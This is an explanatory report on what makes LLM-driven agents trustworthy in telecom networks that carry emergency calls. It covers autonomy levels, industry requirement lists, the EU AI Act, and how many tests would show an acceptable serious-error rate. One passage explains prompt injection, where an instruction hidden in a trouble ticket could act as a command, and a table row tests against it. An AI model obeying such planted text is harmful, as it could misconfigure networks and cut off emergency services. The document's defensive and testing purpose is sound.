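# Trustworthiness Requirements for Autonomous Generative Agents in Mission-Critical Networks

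## What is a network agent, and what makes a network mission-critical?

A network agent is software in which a large language model reads data about a communication network, plans what to do, and calls tools that inspect or change the network. Telecom operators and cloud companies have begun to give these agents work that engineers used to do, from tracing faults to changing router settings. Some of these networks are mission-critical, which means that their failure endangers life, safety or essential services. A public mobile network is a clear example because it carries video clips and emergency calls over the same masts and fibre, so a mistake that interrupts video usually interrupts emergency calls too.

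### The parts of a network and the people who run it

An operator's network is a collection of domains. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists them as radio access, transport, core and data centre. In the radio access network, base stations exchange signals with phones. The transport network carries the traffic onward over fibre and microwave links connected by routers. The core checks who a subscriber is, sets up calls and data sessions, and connects to other operators. Data centres hold the servers on which much of the core now runs as ordinary software.

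Routers use protocols to work out where to send traffic. Inside one network, many use OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), in which routers share a map of their links and each router computes the shortest path. Between networks they use BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), in which each network announces to its neighbours the addresses it can reach.

Staff in a network operations centre monitor the network remotely through telemetry, the counters, logs, alarms and other measurements that equipment sends out. When something looks wrong, a person or a program opens a ticket, a record that tracks the problem until someone closes it. The fix is often a configuration change, an edit to the settings that control how routers, switches or base stations handle traffic. The volume makes this work difficult. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), an operator may manage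 equipment from several vendors across millions of cells and service configurations, and receive more alarms in a day than a control room can read.

### How little downtime is allowed

Operators measure reliability as availability, the share of time a service works. The customary target in telephony is 99.999%, or "five nines", which allows about 5.3 minutes of outage a year. A one-hour outage uses about 11 years of that allowance. Meta's outage in October 2021 and the Rogers outage in Canada in July 2022, which cut many people off from emergency calls, both lasted for hours.

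Downtime increases when a call needs several parts of the network at once. Suppose that radio access, transport, core and data centre are each available 99.999% of the time and fail independently. All four are then working together about 99.996% of the time (0.99999⁴), so the caller loses about 21 minutes of service a year.

Expected yearly downtime is the number of outages a year times their average length, and an agent can change both. A network with one 52-minute outage every ten years just meets the target. An agent that halves the repair time cuts that downtime to 26 minutes, but if it also causes one extra 26-minute outage in the decade, the total returns to 52. An operator therefore has to know both how quickly an agent repairs faults and how often it makes a serious error, meaning an action that breaks a working service.

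### One fault, from alarm to repair

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, calls start to drop at two in the morning at forty base stations on the edge of a city. Monitoring software raises an alarm and opens a ticket. The language model receives the text of the ticket, standing instructions, and a list of the tools it may use.

The model can only produce text, and some of that text is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Here the first request is for a list of recent changes near the fault. The result shows that an engineer edited a router in the transport network fifteen minutes before the alarm. A second request lists that router's OSPF neighbours, and one of the expected two is missing. A third compares the configuration before and after the edit and shows that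 a timer no longer matches the one on the neighbouring router. OSPF routers with mismatched timers do not become neighbours, so all the traffic has moved to the remaining link, which is overloaded and dropping calls.

The agent then proposes restoring the old timer value. A program called a network verifier computes from the configurations how traffic would flow after the edit and checks the result against stated requirements. A person approves the edit, or a written policy allows it. A tool applies it, and the agent checks the telemetry again to see whether the neighbour has returned and calls stay connected. If not, a rollback restores the router's configuration from before the repair, and the agent tries again or calls an engineer.

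Nearly every agent works in a loop of observing, reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), describes much the same sequence for a cloud service that slows down after a routine software release. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service, runs a few queries chosen to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy. Any action that alters the system then goes through policy checks and a trial on a small part of it, and conditions set in advance trigger a rollback. *Networks that reason and act*, a white paper from the vendor Ericsson, divides the work among several agents, each with knowledge of one domain. In that design, the operator's policy determines which repairs the agents carry out and which go to a human.

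### Reading and writing

The first three steps in the invented case only read data from the network. If the model had picked a useless query, it would have lost some time. The repair wrote to the network, and a wrong value there could have taken down the second link as well. Most of the risk comes from writes, though a bad write often starts with misread information. Bilal and colleagues point out that a misread dashboard or an unclear manual can lead to a change that takes a service down.

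They therefore describe an agent's authority by three sets: the tools that can only read, the tools that can write, and the gates, such as checks and approvals, that the agent cannot bypass. They also separate permission to draft a change from permission to apply it, so a cautious operator can let an agent help with configurations but have an engineer apply them. Their review of the evidence published through August 2026 found it comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis and much less complete for configuration change and for closed loops, in which a system measures, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person.

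Human operators, the baseline for judging agents, also make mistakes. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes the "overwhelming majority" of outages to human error during changes. It gives no data for this claim, and TM Forum, a telecom industry association, has some reason to make it because it promotes autonomous networks. If the claim is even roughly right, though, configuration changes are where an agent could help most if it works well and do the most damage if it doesn't.

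### What separates an agent from a script

Operators have automated networks for decades. Zhang and colleagues divide this history into three eras. In the first, engineers wrote scripts and rules that ran set commands when a particular alarm appeared. In the second, programmable equipment and more detailed telemetry let software optimise the network, for example by adjusting base stations to save energy within limits that engineers had set. Language models belong to the third era, in which operators still use the older tools alongside them.

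A network agent accepts an open-ended instruction, such as "find out why the hospital's calls are dropping and fix it", whereas a script accepts only the cases its author foresaw and an optimiser needs a numerical goal. This makes it similar to an older idea, intent-based networking, in which an intent specifies what the network should achieve but not the device commands that achieve it. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) places intents at several layers, with a business intent giving rise to a service intent, which in turn gives rise to demands on particular resources. Machines need a formal vocabulary to exchange intents reliably, and the blueprint would use generative AI to translate a customer's ordinary language into it.

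The translation is a new source of error. "Keep the hospital's traffic separate" might mean that other customers must never be able to reach it, or that it needs its own capacity. An agent could pick the wrong meaning and carry it out without error.

An agent's output can also vary between runs. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one of the likely candidates at random. The same alarm on two nights may lead to different queries and, sometimes, a different repair. A faulty script fails in the same way each time it gets the same input, so an engineer can reproduce the fault and remove it. Ericsson, which sells the technology, describes generative AI as non-deterministic and prone to making things up.

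In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis and engineers at Huawei argue that engineers can specify exactly which outputs of a lift controller are right for which inputs, and then test or prove that the controller complies. They argue that nobody can build an objective way to check the answers of a system that works in language, which leaves only statistical testing. They find it conceivable to use such systems in conversation with a human, but "unthinkable" to integrate them into highly critical industrial systems that run on their own.

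A good reply to this, at least for networks, is that the configuration a model produces can be specified, even though its reasoning may be hard to specify. Whether point A can still reach point B after an edit has a definite answer, and Bilal and colleagues note that network engineering has mature tools for finding it. But these tools check only what someone has thought to specify, and they don't show whether the agent understood the request. Sifakis and his co-authors themselves expect networks to end up with hybrids of AI and conventional components.

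### Which control loops a language model can serve

Agents are too slow for some network jobs. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that specifies open radio equipment, sorts radio control into three timescales. Control loops under 10 milliseconds run inside the base station, where software decides which phone transmits next and on which frequencies. In loops between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, a nearby controller can move phones from one cell to another or balance load. Loops above 1 second handle policies, energy saving, configuration and fault repair.

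A language model fits the last of these bands. Suppose a model produces 50 fragments of text a second and needs 200 of them to reason briefly and write one tool request. Each request then takes 4 seconds, and a diagnosis with five requests takes 20, not counting the time the tools take. A small model giving a very short answer might be fast enough for the upper part of the middle band, but an agent that repeats its loop several times would not be. Ericsson also names latency as a limit at the millisecond scale, and leaves work with strict real-time requirements to dedicated systems that the agents can use.

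A slow agent can still cause harm quickly. If it makes a mistake when rewriting the policy that a fast controller follows, the controller will apply that mistake many times a second until someone notices.

### Autonomy levels, and where operators stand

The industry usually measures network autonomy on TM Forum's scale, which runs from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous network). The scale divides operations into five tasks, and each level assigns those tasks to people, the system, or both.

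| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

The large step is from level 3 to level 4, where people stop sharing in the decisions and only help set the goals. *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, from the mobile standards body 3GPP, has the same grid and adds that, at every level, a decision reviewed by a human overrides a conflicting one generated by the system. The grid doesn't measure how often the system is right, so Zhang and colleagues warn that the degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether a system should be trusted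 to change the network.

A level also usually applies to one job in one domain, such as fault management in the radio access network, rather than to a whole operator. Press releases tend to omit this distinction. According to Telecoms Tech News, TM Forum had issued 40 validations across 17 operators as of June 2026. Each validation covers a single scenario, so an operator with two of them may be at Level 2 or 3 in everything else it runs.

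TM Forum's March 2026 report, as summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, places most operators between Levels 2 and 3 of network autonomy. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum admits that its evaluation tool is too subjective. Fierce Network contrasts the report with Accenture's finding that 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), a Blue Planet executive says that operators claim Levels 3 to 4 in public, while one very large North American carrier has acknowledged being between 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation software, so it gains if operators feel behind. But because operators report their own scores and TM Forum's tool is subjective, the lower estimates deserve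 at least as much weight as the higher ones.

These averages combine kinds of work with very different scores. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports how 45 operators scored themselves between 2024 and 2026. Energy efficiency averages 3.9 and fault management 2.7. Network change management, the work of adjusting equipment and its configuration, averages 1.9, the lowest of the areas tested. Bain blames old support systems, the mixture of vendors, and data that sits in different departments. Caution probably plays a part too, since a failed configuration change can take down the service, while a failed attempt to save energy wastes some electricity.

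## What must an agent satisfy to be called trustworthy, and who says so?

An autonomy level doesn't show whether a system's decisions are good enough for a network that carries emergency calls. The industry's usual word for a system that meets that standard is "trustworthy". *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks* (Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as trustworthy if it meets a set of requirements, such as robustness, safety and security, and someone has verified that it does. Several organisations have since listed requirements for network agents, and their lists differ a good deal.

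### Four lists of requirements

The longest list comes from *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), published by the NGMN Alliance, an association led by mobile operators. It starts from the premise that an AI must earn the same trust as an experienced engineer before operators will let it run a network at Level 4, and it sets out twelve security and trust mechanisms. Before a change, the agent needs a provable identity, narrow permissions that expire when the task ends, and a rehearsal on a digital twin, an emulated or simulated copy of the network. During the change, monitoring software watches for unusual behaviour, and engineers have a kill switch that shuts the agent down in an orderly way and saves its logs. Afterwards, auditors use those logs to reconstruct what happened. Under some of the other mechanisms, the agent starts under supervision and receives more responsibility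 as its record improves.

Most of these are controls around an agent. An agent with a verified identity, a narrow role and perfect logs could still choose the wrong repair. NGMN suggests measures that would reveal this, including decision accuracy and the success rate of changes, but it sets no values for them. It also acknowledges that the industry is still debating how to measure and certify trustworthiness.

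GSMA's *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026) is more concerned with how agents work together. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, wrote it with Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. The paper argues that most agent software comes from general-purpose computing, whereas telecom agents act on physical infrastructure under strict timing and safety constraints. Its requirements cover nine areas: multi-agent operation, communication that respects quality of service, service continuity, allocation of resources to tasks, interaction through intents, governance, security, extensibility and interoperability. The accuracy of an agent's decisions is not a separate area.

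Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) builds on the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which the company adopted in 2019. The guidelines cover human oversight, transparency, privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. Ericsson adds risks specific to agents. An error can pass from one agent to the next, or stay in an agent's memory and affect later work. A tool may have much broader powers than the job needs. An agent can take so many sequences of actions that nobody can test them all.

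Ericsson is also the most explicit about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in data that the model reads. A language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text, so a sentence planted in a trouble ticket could work as a command. According to Ericsson, no known technique reliably prevents this. The company therefore recommends putting checks around the model in ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions hidden in text. It recommends the same checks where an agent works too fast for a person to approve each step.

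The shortest list of requirements comes from an academic paper, *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025). It defines a trustworthy network agent as robust, interpretable, secure, fair and governable throughout its life. It derives these five requirements from a risk framework by the US standards institute NIST and from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The paper's own design pairs a language model with a conventional optimiser and includes a mechanism for each requirement.

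### Where the lists agree, and whose interests they serve

All four lists include security and some form of governance. NGMN, Ericsson and the two academics also want a record that people can audit. They disagree more about the value of explanations. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein treat the model's written reasoning as the source of interpretability. Ericsson warns that a language model's step-by-step explanations have the same reliability problems as its other output. Ericsson's caution seems right for a mission-critical network. If an agent writes that it changed a timer because the neighbouring router used a different value, an engineer can check both values, but it is much harder to establish that the difference caused the change. A log of what the agent read, requested and altered is therefore better evidence than its explanation.

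Sources define fairness differently. For Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, it means symmetric treatment of the companies that share a radio network. Ericsson's definition is broader and includes bias that a model picks up from its training data. Fairness is not among NGMN's twelve mechanisms or GSMA's nine areas. A public network can't treat all traffic equally, because emergency calls need priority. A sensible requirement would compare how the network treats customers who have bought the same service.

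NGMN stands out for proposing reputation scores that would rise or fall with an agent's record and affect what it may do. However, an agent could close thousands of routine tickets correctly and so gain permission for a kind of router change it has never attempted. To prevent this, the scores would have to be specific to the type of change. NGMN proposes scores with several dimensions, which could allow this, but does not say how an operator should set the thresholds.

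People from China Mobile and Vodafone led the project behind NGMN's report, and contributors included Ericsson, Nokia, Dell and ZTE. Operators buy equipment from several vendors and want to combine those vendors' agents, which helps explain why many of the report's twelve gaps concern common protocols, data models and vocabulary. Vendors can accept common interfaces because, as NGMN points out, they may enlarge the market. The same companies are less eager to publish a failure rate above which an operator should reject a product.

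GSMA wants agent protocols to become part of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Khalifa University and GSMA Define The Foundational Role Of AI*, the contributors to GSMA's paper include Deutsche Telekom, Huawei, IBM and Nokia. Ericsson presents trustworthiness partly as compliance and partly as something customers expect and competitors will offer. Nikaein is also affiliated with the company BubbleRAN, and the pillars he and Chatzistefanidis set out closely fit the system they propose. These interests don't make the requirements wrong, but they may help explain why the lists contain many features to build and few targets that a product could fail to meet.

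Agents in live networks must also meet requirements that can be skipped in a demonstration. Two of NGMN's project leaders say in Fierce Network's *NGMN* that live networks with several agents need agent identities, although a single-agent proof of concept could do without them. They also say that a company can tell a software engineer who has used up a monthly allowance of AI credits to stop, but that stopping an agent that keeps a service running may harm the service. Spending limits therefore need the same scrutiny as any other part of the system that can switch the agent off.

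### Can anyone check an answer that needs interpretation?

All these lists depend on someone being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sifakis and colleagues use a classification of systems to argue that no one can do this for systems that work in language.

One of its two criteria is how a system interacts with its surroundings. A transformer takes an input and returns an output, as a chatbot does. A predictor or analyser reads a stream of data and produces knowledge about it, as in weather forecasting. A controller acts, observes the effect and acts again. A controller is static if engineers can work out every possible interaction in advance, as they can for a thermostat, and dynamic if it has to adapt to interactions that nobody could list beforehand.

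Sifakis and colleagues also call a system "technical" if mathematics can define the correct relation between its inputs and outputs. A lift controller is technical, and so is a chess program, even one that uses AI. A system is "non-technical" if its inputs or outputs are things like language or images, which someone has to interpret. They put chatbots, self-driving cars and systems that analyse the root causes of faults in this group. In its most general sense, they write, an autonomous system is a non-technical dynamic controller, which is the hardest combination.

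The correct output of a non-technical system depends on what the input means, so testers lack what the paper calls an oracle, an objective way to decide whether an answer is correct. Even for technical AI systems, there are no accepted rules for when tests have covered enough, so testers have to rely on statistical testing there too.

The strength of the argument depends on what counts as part of the system, because a network verifier can check a configuration regardless of how the model produced it. The argument is strong against a model that reads a customer's request and acts on it directly. It is weaker if an engineer first turns the request into specifications, which are testable statements such as "the hospital can reach the emergency exchange", and the verifier rejects any configuration that violates them. Turning the request into specifications still requires interpretation, but a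 person can review that step separately.

Fault diagnosis is also easier to check than its place in the non-technical group suggests. A tester can break a particular link in a laboratory network and ask the agent what is wrong. The agent has to interpret the alarms, but the tester already knows the answer and can score the diagnosis objectively. The test covers only faults that someone thought to inject, so it can't prove that the agent will diagnose every fault in service.

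Sifakis and colleagues point out that traditional certification assumes a product doesn't change after it passes. Car makers already break that rule when they update critical software automatically. An operator has the same problem when a supplier replaces the language model inside an agent, because the earlier certification results describe a different system. Similarly, NGMN notes that an agent that learns during operation may no longer pass the certification it once passed.

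### What a system can infer, verify and execute

Zhang and colleagues offer a definition that accommodates both sides of this dispute. They consider autonomy trustworthy when the conclusions a system can draw, the conclusions it can check, and the actions it is permitted to take all match under the operator's governance. In the case of the dropped calls, an agent might infer that a mismatched timer caused the fault, and a verifier might confirm that the old value would restore the missing link. If the operator has authorised the agent to change timers on that class of router, all three match. If the agent instead suspects a software bug in the base stations and cannot test a patch, it should pass its suspicion to an engineer, however plausible its reasoning.

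To compare systems in these terms, the paper profiles each one on five axes.

| Axis | What it describes | Lowest rung | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | How the system chooses an action | Fixed rules that react to current readings | Planning that compares alternatives and their later effects |
| Adaptability | How its behaviour changes over time | Fixed until a person changes it | Detects changed conditions and updates itself within set limits |
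| Knowledge | What information it has, and in what form | Raw counters and logs | Digital twins, past incidents, and knowledge of its own limits |
| Control delegation | Who has authority to act | People select and approve every substantive action | The system governs itself within declared conditions |
| Interface | How it exchanges goals and evidence with people and other systems | Commands for individual devices | Conversation, with explanations |

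Two of the paper's examples show why it rejects a single maturity scale. B4, the system Google uses to steer traffic between its data centres, optimises for explicit goals, uses models of its own domain, and has an ordinary programming interface. It acts within its scope without asking for approval. An assistant that uses a language model to draft configuration changes ranks higher on decision logic, knowledge and interface because it learns from data, draws on outside documents and converses with engineers. It ranks lower on control delegation because a person must still approve or apply its drafts. A single score would rank one system as more advanced but give an operator little help in deciding which to trust with a change.

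A higher rung isn't always better, either. Zhang and colleagues note that for some tasks an optimiser with explicit constraints is easier to audit than a policy learned from data. A formal intent that a machine can check may also be safer than a conversation in which the two sides misunderstand each other. An agent that updates itself can cope better with changing traffic, but each update might break something that used to work. In their view, TM Forum's levels mostly measure how much control is delegated and leave out most of what would justify delegating it.

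In this framework, safeguards such as verification, rollback and escalation to a human limit the damage from a bad decision, but the authors insist that they can't make up for inadequate knowledge or control capability. This seems right, because if an agent works from an outdated map of the network, the verifier may use the same map and approve the same mistake.

Still, the paper doesn't set a threshold for how good an agent's knowledge must be before it may act without approval, and it assigns systems to levels by qualitative judgement. It treats security and assurance as constraints on all five axes, so a system's profile omits the error rate, which is what an operator most needs to know. Three of the eight authors work at Nokia Bell Labs, part of a company that sells network equipment, but the framework makes advanced products look less impressive than a ladder would.

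### What technical standards ask for

Formal standards so far mostly define vocabulary, architecture and interfaces rather than the missing thresholds. 3GPP has specifications for autonomy levels and for managing a network through intents. NGMN credits these specifications with giving the industry common terms, but finds that they are largely confined to management functions and that 3GPP's autonomy levels seem to assume human oversight whenever a task crosses domains.

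At ETSI, the European telecom standards institute, the ZSM group has designed an architecture for "zero-touch" management, in which closed loops in each domain report to loops above them. A second group, ENI, works on management systems that take context into account when applying policy. NGMN observes that ZSM doesn't prescribe how intelligent agents should be structured or interact, which leaves much of the design to implementers.

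The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a reference architecture for machine learning in networks and a focus group on autonomous networks, whose work NGMN calls nascent. A technical report from ITU (2025) covers generative AI agents more directly. Unlike the requirements listed above, some of its requirements concern what a telecom network must provide so that agents can work with it.

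Zhang and colleagues compared 13 such initiatives, including industry frameworks, on their five axes. They judged that eight strongly emphasise the interface, only TM Forum's strongly emphasises control delegation, and none strongly emphasises decision logic or adaptability. These ratings are a matter of interpretation, but they fit NGMN's review, which found no standard framework for agent identity, authorisation and safe operation across domains. NGMN cautions that its review isn't exhaustive and that others may already be working on some of the gaps. In June 2026, for instance, the internet standards body IETF approved a session on communication between agents that could lead to a new working group.

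An operator could therefore follow the existing standards closely and still have an agent that often picks the wrong repair. Compliance would make the agent easier to connect and supervise, but it wouldn't show that the agent is reliable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 has legal force and places stricter duties on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. These include AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's preamble explains "critical digital infrastructure" by referring to another EU law's list, which includes providers of public communication networks.

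Whether a network agent is a safety component is less clear. As adopted in 2024, the Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. An agent that could cut off emergency calls by misconfiguring a router seems to fit. But the preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. On that reading, an agent that does this job would be high-risk, while one that optimises routing might not be. The preamble guides interpretation but doesn't override the articles, so an operator who gives an agent write access to a network that carries emergency traffic would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

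Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow automatic logging of events throughout its lifetime. Other articles require the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. NGMN's orderly kill switch would help to meet the last of these requirements.

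Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must withstand, as far as possible, errors and inconsistencies within itself or its environment. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs corrupt later inputs.

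The Act gives no figure for what is appropriate, and for critical infrastructure the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. An operator that develops an agent and puts it into service under its own name would be both provider and user. It would be legally required to choose metrics, document them and answer to the authorities for the choice, but it would also make the first judgement that the agent is good enough.

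These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, so operators that deploy agents before then have to set their own standard.

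### From adjectives to tests

Neither the industry's lists nor the law defines a passing result, so an operator has to turn each adjective into a claim that a test could disprove. "Robust" is a good example because the AI Act, Ericsson and the two academics all require it, and it is easy to leave vague.

The first step is to specify what the agent must be robust against. For the agent that repaired the mismatched timer, an operator might list different vendors' equipment, alarms that arrive out of order, tickets worded differently, and partial loss of telemetry. Without such a list, any failure could count as a case the agent was never meant to handle.

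Ericsson recommends two kinds of test that suit this purpose. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Renaming the routers consistently or shuffling the alarms leaves the timer mismatched, so the agent should still find the mismatch and propose an equivalent repair. In a directional expectation test, the change should alter the answer in a predictable way. If the tester corrects the timer but gives the two routers different passwords, the agent should identify the password mismatch instead of the timer. An agent that has only learned to associate dropped calls with timers would pass the invariance test and fail this one.

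Testers should compare the effects of the proposed repairs, since a language model may write the same correct repair in several ways. They also need to run every case, including the unaltered one, many times, because the agent's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

Suppose the agent repairs the original fault in 96 of 100 runs. It succeeds in 94 of 100 runs when the alarms are shuffled and in 71 of 100 when one router's telemetry is missing. The difference between 96 and 94 could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The fall to 71 is about five times its standard error, so the missing telemetry almost certainly matters.

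Suppose that in 27 of the 29 failures the agent recognised that it lacked information and called an engineer, which took some time, but in the other two it reconfigured a healthy router. Those two are serious errors, and each might have caused an outage on a live network. A single success rate would hide this difference, so the requirement needs a limit for each kind of failure. One version would be: "For every alteration on the list, the rate of correct repairs stays within 5 percentage points of the unaltered rate, and the rate of serious errors stays below 1 in 1,000." The agent in this example fails the first part, and 100 runs are too few to show that any agent meets the second.

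Proof is better than testing where it is available. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues describe formal verification, which can prove that a neural network's output stays within bounds for every input in a defined range. They apply it to a model that classifies network traffic, whose inputs are numbers with a range that is easy to state. The set of all harmless rewordings of a trouble ticket is hard to define, so the evidence for an agent's language model will mostly be statistical. Proof is still possible for the configuration the agent produces.

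The same treatment works for the other adjectives. The thresholds in the table are examples, and each operator would set its own based on the harm a failure could cause.

| Adjective | A measurable statement | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The agent names the correct device and cause in at least 95% of runs on a set of injected faults | Laboratory test with known answers |
| Safe | No change reaches the network if it would violate a listed specification, such as "every base station can reach the emergency exchange" | Network verifier before the change, telemetry afterwards |
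| Robust | For each listed alteration, correct repairs fall by at most 5 percentage points and serious errors stay below 1 in 1,000 | Repeated invariance and directional tests |
| Secure | No instruction planted in a ticket, log or manual leads to a write outside the agent's permissions | Simulated attacks, and inspection of the code that enforces permissions |
| Interpretable | An engineer who wasn't on duty can reconstruct every read, write and approval from the log within 30 minutes | Audit of a random sample of incidents |
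| Fair | Under congestion, customers with the same contract receive capacity within 2% of each other | Measurement under simulated and real load |
| Governable | Every running agent has a named owner and a test record for its exact version, including the language model | Inspection of records |
| Open to human oversight | An engineer can halt the agent within 10 seconds, and the network is then in a known configuration | Timed drill, including halts in the middle of a change |
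| Interoperable | The same intent satisfies the same specifications on every supported vendor's equipment | Comparison on a digital twin or in a mixed laboratory network |

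## How reliable is reliable enough, and how many tests would show it?

An operator should derive its limit on serious errors from the service it has promised its customers. Once the limit is a number, simple statistics give the amount of testing needed to support a claim that an agent meets it.

### From a service target to an error rate

An operator might reserve half of the yearly five-nines allowance, about 2.6 minutes, for outages that the agent causes, and keep the rest for fibre cuts, power failures and human mistakes. If a typical serious error cuts off 5% of customers for 50 minutes, it costs the average customer 2.5 minutes, so the operator can tolerate about one a year. For an agent that makes 10,000 changes a year, the limit is then one serious error in 10,000 changes. In general:

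highest error rate per change = downtime allowed per year ÷ (changes per year × length of an outage × share of customers affected)

The limit tightens as the agent does more work. At 100,000 changes a year, it would be 1 in 100,000.

Total downtime may be the wrong thing to limit, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that in air traffic control a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones, so the number of incidents matters too. A network operator might likewise want a separate, stricter limit for errors that block emergency calls.

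"One a year" is also only an average. If each change has a probability p of causing a serious error, the probability of at least one in n changes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 10,000 changes a year, this is 63%, so an agent that exactly meets the target has no serious errors in 37% of years. An agent with twice the error probability would still have none in about one year in seven, so a single year without serious errors is weak evidence that an agent meets the target.

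### The 3/n rule

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a serious error. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. An agent with a higher error rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

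To show that an agent meets a limit of one serious error in 10,000 changes, the operator needs about 30,000 trials without a serious error. A flawless run on 480 different tasks shows only that the serious error rate is probably below 0.6%. At 10,000 changes a year, that could still mean about 60 serious errors.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The question applies to networks too, because a test that checks only whether a new route works won't show that the change cut off another customer.

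A good agent can fail a test this strict. One whose true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 30,000 trials. After one error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further errors. Engineers may prefer to fix the fault, but that produces a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't.

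### Running the same tasks again

An operator with 480 tasks could run each one 63 times and collect just over 30,000 results. If all were clean, the agent would be very reliable on those 480 tasks. But if the agent always gets one kind of change wrong, and that kind makes up 1 in 200 of the network's real changes, a random selection of 480 tasks would have about a 9% chance of including none of it. Rerunning those tasks would then never reveal the problem, and the agent would make about 50 serious errors a year.

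Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty. If an agent attempts M randomly chosen tasks N times each, the variance of its average success rate is

(τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's true chance of success differs between tasks, and v is the variance of a single attempt at a task, averaged over tasks. More attempts per task reduce only v/N, while more tasks reduce the whole expression. The Microsoft researchers warn that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, a problem that can grow as a network changes.

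Each test needs to be run repeatedly, because an agent that gets a task wrong one time in five will still pass a single run 80% of the time. Researchers therefore report two measures besides the average success rate. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that changes live networks, because a correct second attempt doesn't undo an outage caused by the first.

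The two measures distinguish agents that have the same average. One agent might fail 10% of the time on every task, while another always fails the same 10% of tasks and never fails the rest. Both average 90%, but the first has a pass^5 of 59% and the second 90%. An operator would probably prefer the second agent because engineers could identify the tasks it fails and do those themselves.

Current agents' results vary a good deal between runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on a general assistant benchmark and a customer service benchmark. They turned off random sampling where the models allowed it, but outcomes still varied. Over two years of model releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose substantially while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at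 least as consistent as larger ones. Neither benchmark involves networks, and the researchers used only one agent design for each, so the exact scores may not apply to network agents or other designs.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in five agents on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs. But some weaknesses are stable. In one category of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got a task fully right on all three attempts. Operators therefore need many different tasks to find the kinds of change an agent can't make, and several runs of each task to find those it makes unreliably.

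### How errors build up over steps

An agent may take twenty steps of reading, reasoning and calling tools to make a single change. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all twenty are right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one change in five involves an error. If every such error were serious, each step would have to go wrong less than once in 200,000 times to keep serious errors below 1 in 10,000 changes.

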